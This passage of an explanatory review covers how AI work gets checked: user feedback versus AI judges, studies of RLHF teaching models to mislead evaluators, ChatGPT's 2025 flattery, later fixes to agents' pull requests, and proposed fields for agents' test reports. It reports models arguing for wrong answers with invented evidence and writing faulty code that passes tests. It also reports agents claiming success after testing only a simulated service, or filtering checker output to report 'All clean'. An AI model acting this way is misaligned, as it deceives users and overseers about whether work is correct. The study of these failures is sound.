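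These results seem to conflict with FaithDetector's success. FaithDetector probably did better partly because it used a much newer model than Advani's judges. Its task was also easier, because it only had to compare each claim with a record it could read. Advani's judges had to work out whether the system had ended up in the right state, which the record might not show directly.

### What users notice and what they approve

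People who use an answer can notice problems that a model misses. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to difficult questions, then had a model revise each answer with or without simulated user feedback. With feedback that explained how to fix the problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors, compared with 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B improved from 42.7% to 77.9%. With feedback from real conversations, the rates rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

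The researchers then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which revision was better. On the real conversations, it chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's, and otherwise preferred the uncorrected answer or declared a tie. The judge seemed to favor improvements in style, and it did worse on problems that a similar model couldn't fix without help. User reports may therefore be most valuable on the questions where another AI's opinion is least useful.

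The results for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors, because a model also labeled which revisions had fixed the problem, and its labels agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. User feedback also needs sorting, since a model classified only 48% of the comments as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. Others expressed a personal wish, such as for a vegan version of a recipe.

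Feedback that identifies a fault is more useful than general approval, because models can learn to win approval without being right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly, usually using a second model that predicts the ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to spot mistakes. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

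| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, earlier human evaluations | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct answers barely changed. After training, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

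However, the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the experiment's code and found that it cut the texts so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The model that supplied the rewards was not given the texts, so it could reward a persuasive argument but not check it. When the three researchers repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, the full texts and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model.

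In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team argues that cutting long texts is common in training, and that real evaluators don't have time to read them either. That is a fair defence of studying such conditions, but the experiment shows only what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its rewards has the information needed to tell right from wrong. It gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in better training.

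A 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI named a training reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the causes, in an account cited in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026).

### Fixes that come later

Some defects appear only after everyone has accepted the work. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for such defects in popular open-source projects, where developers propose a change in a pull request and merge it if they accept it. For each merged pull request by an agent, they searched the next 30 days for another that was labelled as a fix and changed at least one of the same files. An AI judge, which the researchers checked against human reviewers, then decided whether the later pull request repaired a problem that the earlier one had introduced.

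Of 4,505 merged pull requests from AI agents, 22.9% had a possible follow-up fix and 4.5% had a verified one. The judge was probably wrong about roughly one in ten of the verified fixes, which would lower the rate to 4.1%.

Even so, 4.5% almost certainly underestimates how often the merged code was faulty. The search missed repairs in other files, repairs after 30 days, and repairs included in pull requests with another purpose. It also couldn't count defects that nobody had found or bothered to fix. A mistake in a rarely used feature may stay there for years, so a project with careless users could have a lower rate of fixes than one with attentive users. Since the same agent wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes, mistakes that the agent couldn't recognise may be especially likely to be missing from the count.

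The comparison with people is more informative, because the same search rules applied to both. In the same projects and period, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39. Harder tasks or closer attention to agents' code could explain part of the difference. All the agents' work dates from before August 2025, so the figures may not apply to current agents.

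### What a useful report would record

If a report contains only the word "worked", the next reader has nothing to check. Yang and colleagues propose that agents name the version they tested, the test conditions and the record that supports the claim, and state what they haven't checked. For an answer on a public exchange, such a report could contain the following.

| Field | What to record | Mistake it could expose |
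|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact version of the answer and of the software | The fix works only with an older library, or the test ran on old code |
| Environment | Operating system, settings, and whether connected services were real or simulated | The fix works only on the reporter's machine |
| Command run | The exact command and its input | The test never used the part that was broken |
| Output | The complete result, including warnings and errors | The reporter overlooked or filtered out a failure |

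In one of Yang's cases, an agent tested a plug-in with a simulated service and assured the user that it should start normally. The plug-in hung as soon as the user tried it with the real service. A report that included the test environment would have shown that nobody had tested the plug-in with the real service yet. In another case, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to the line that gave the number of files checked, then reported "All clean". The full output would have been better evidence, because that line can appear even when the checker finds errors.

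In the case of the missing database tables, a command that listed the tables after a restart would have returned nothing, and the agent could have found the mistake before the user did.

Agents can also invent or misquote output, so it would be safer for the platform's software to record the command and its result. It could also log the start of each attempt, which would show how many agents tried a fix and never reported back. It could request a second report after 30 days, when some of the later failures would have appeared. Nobody has tested whether reports like these lead people or agents to choose better answers.
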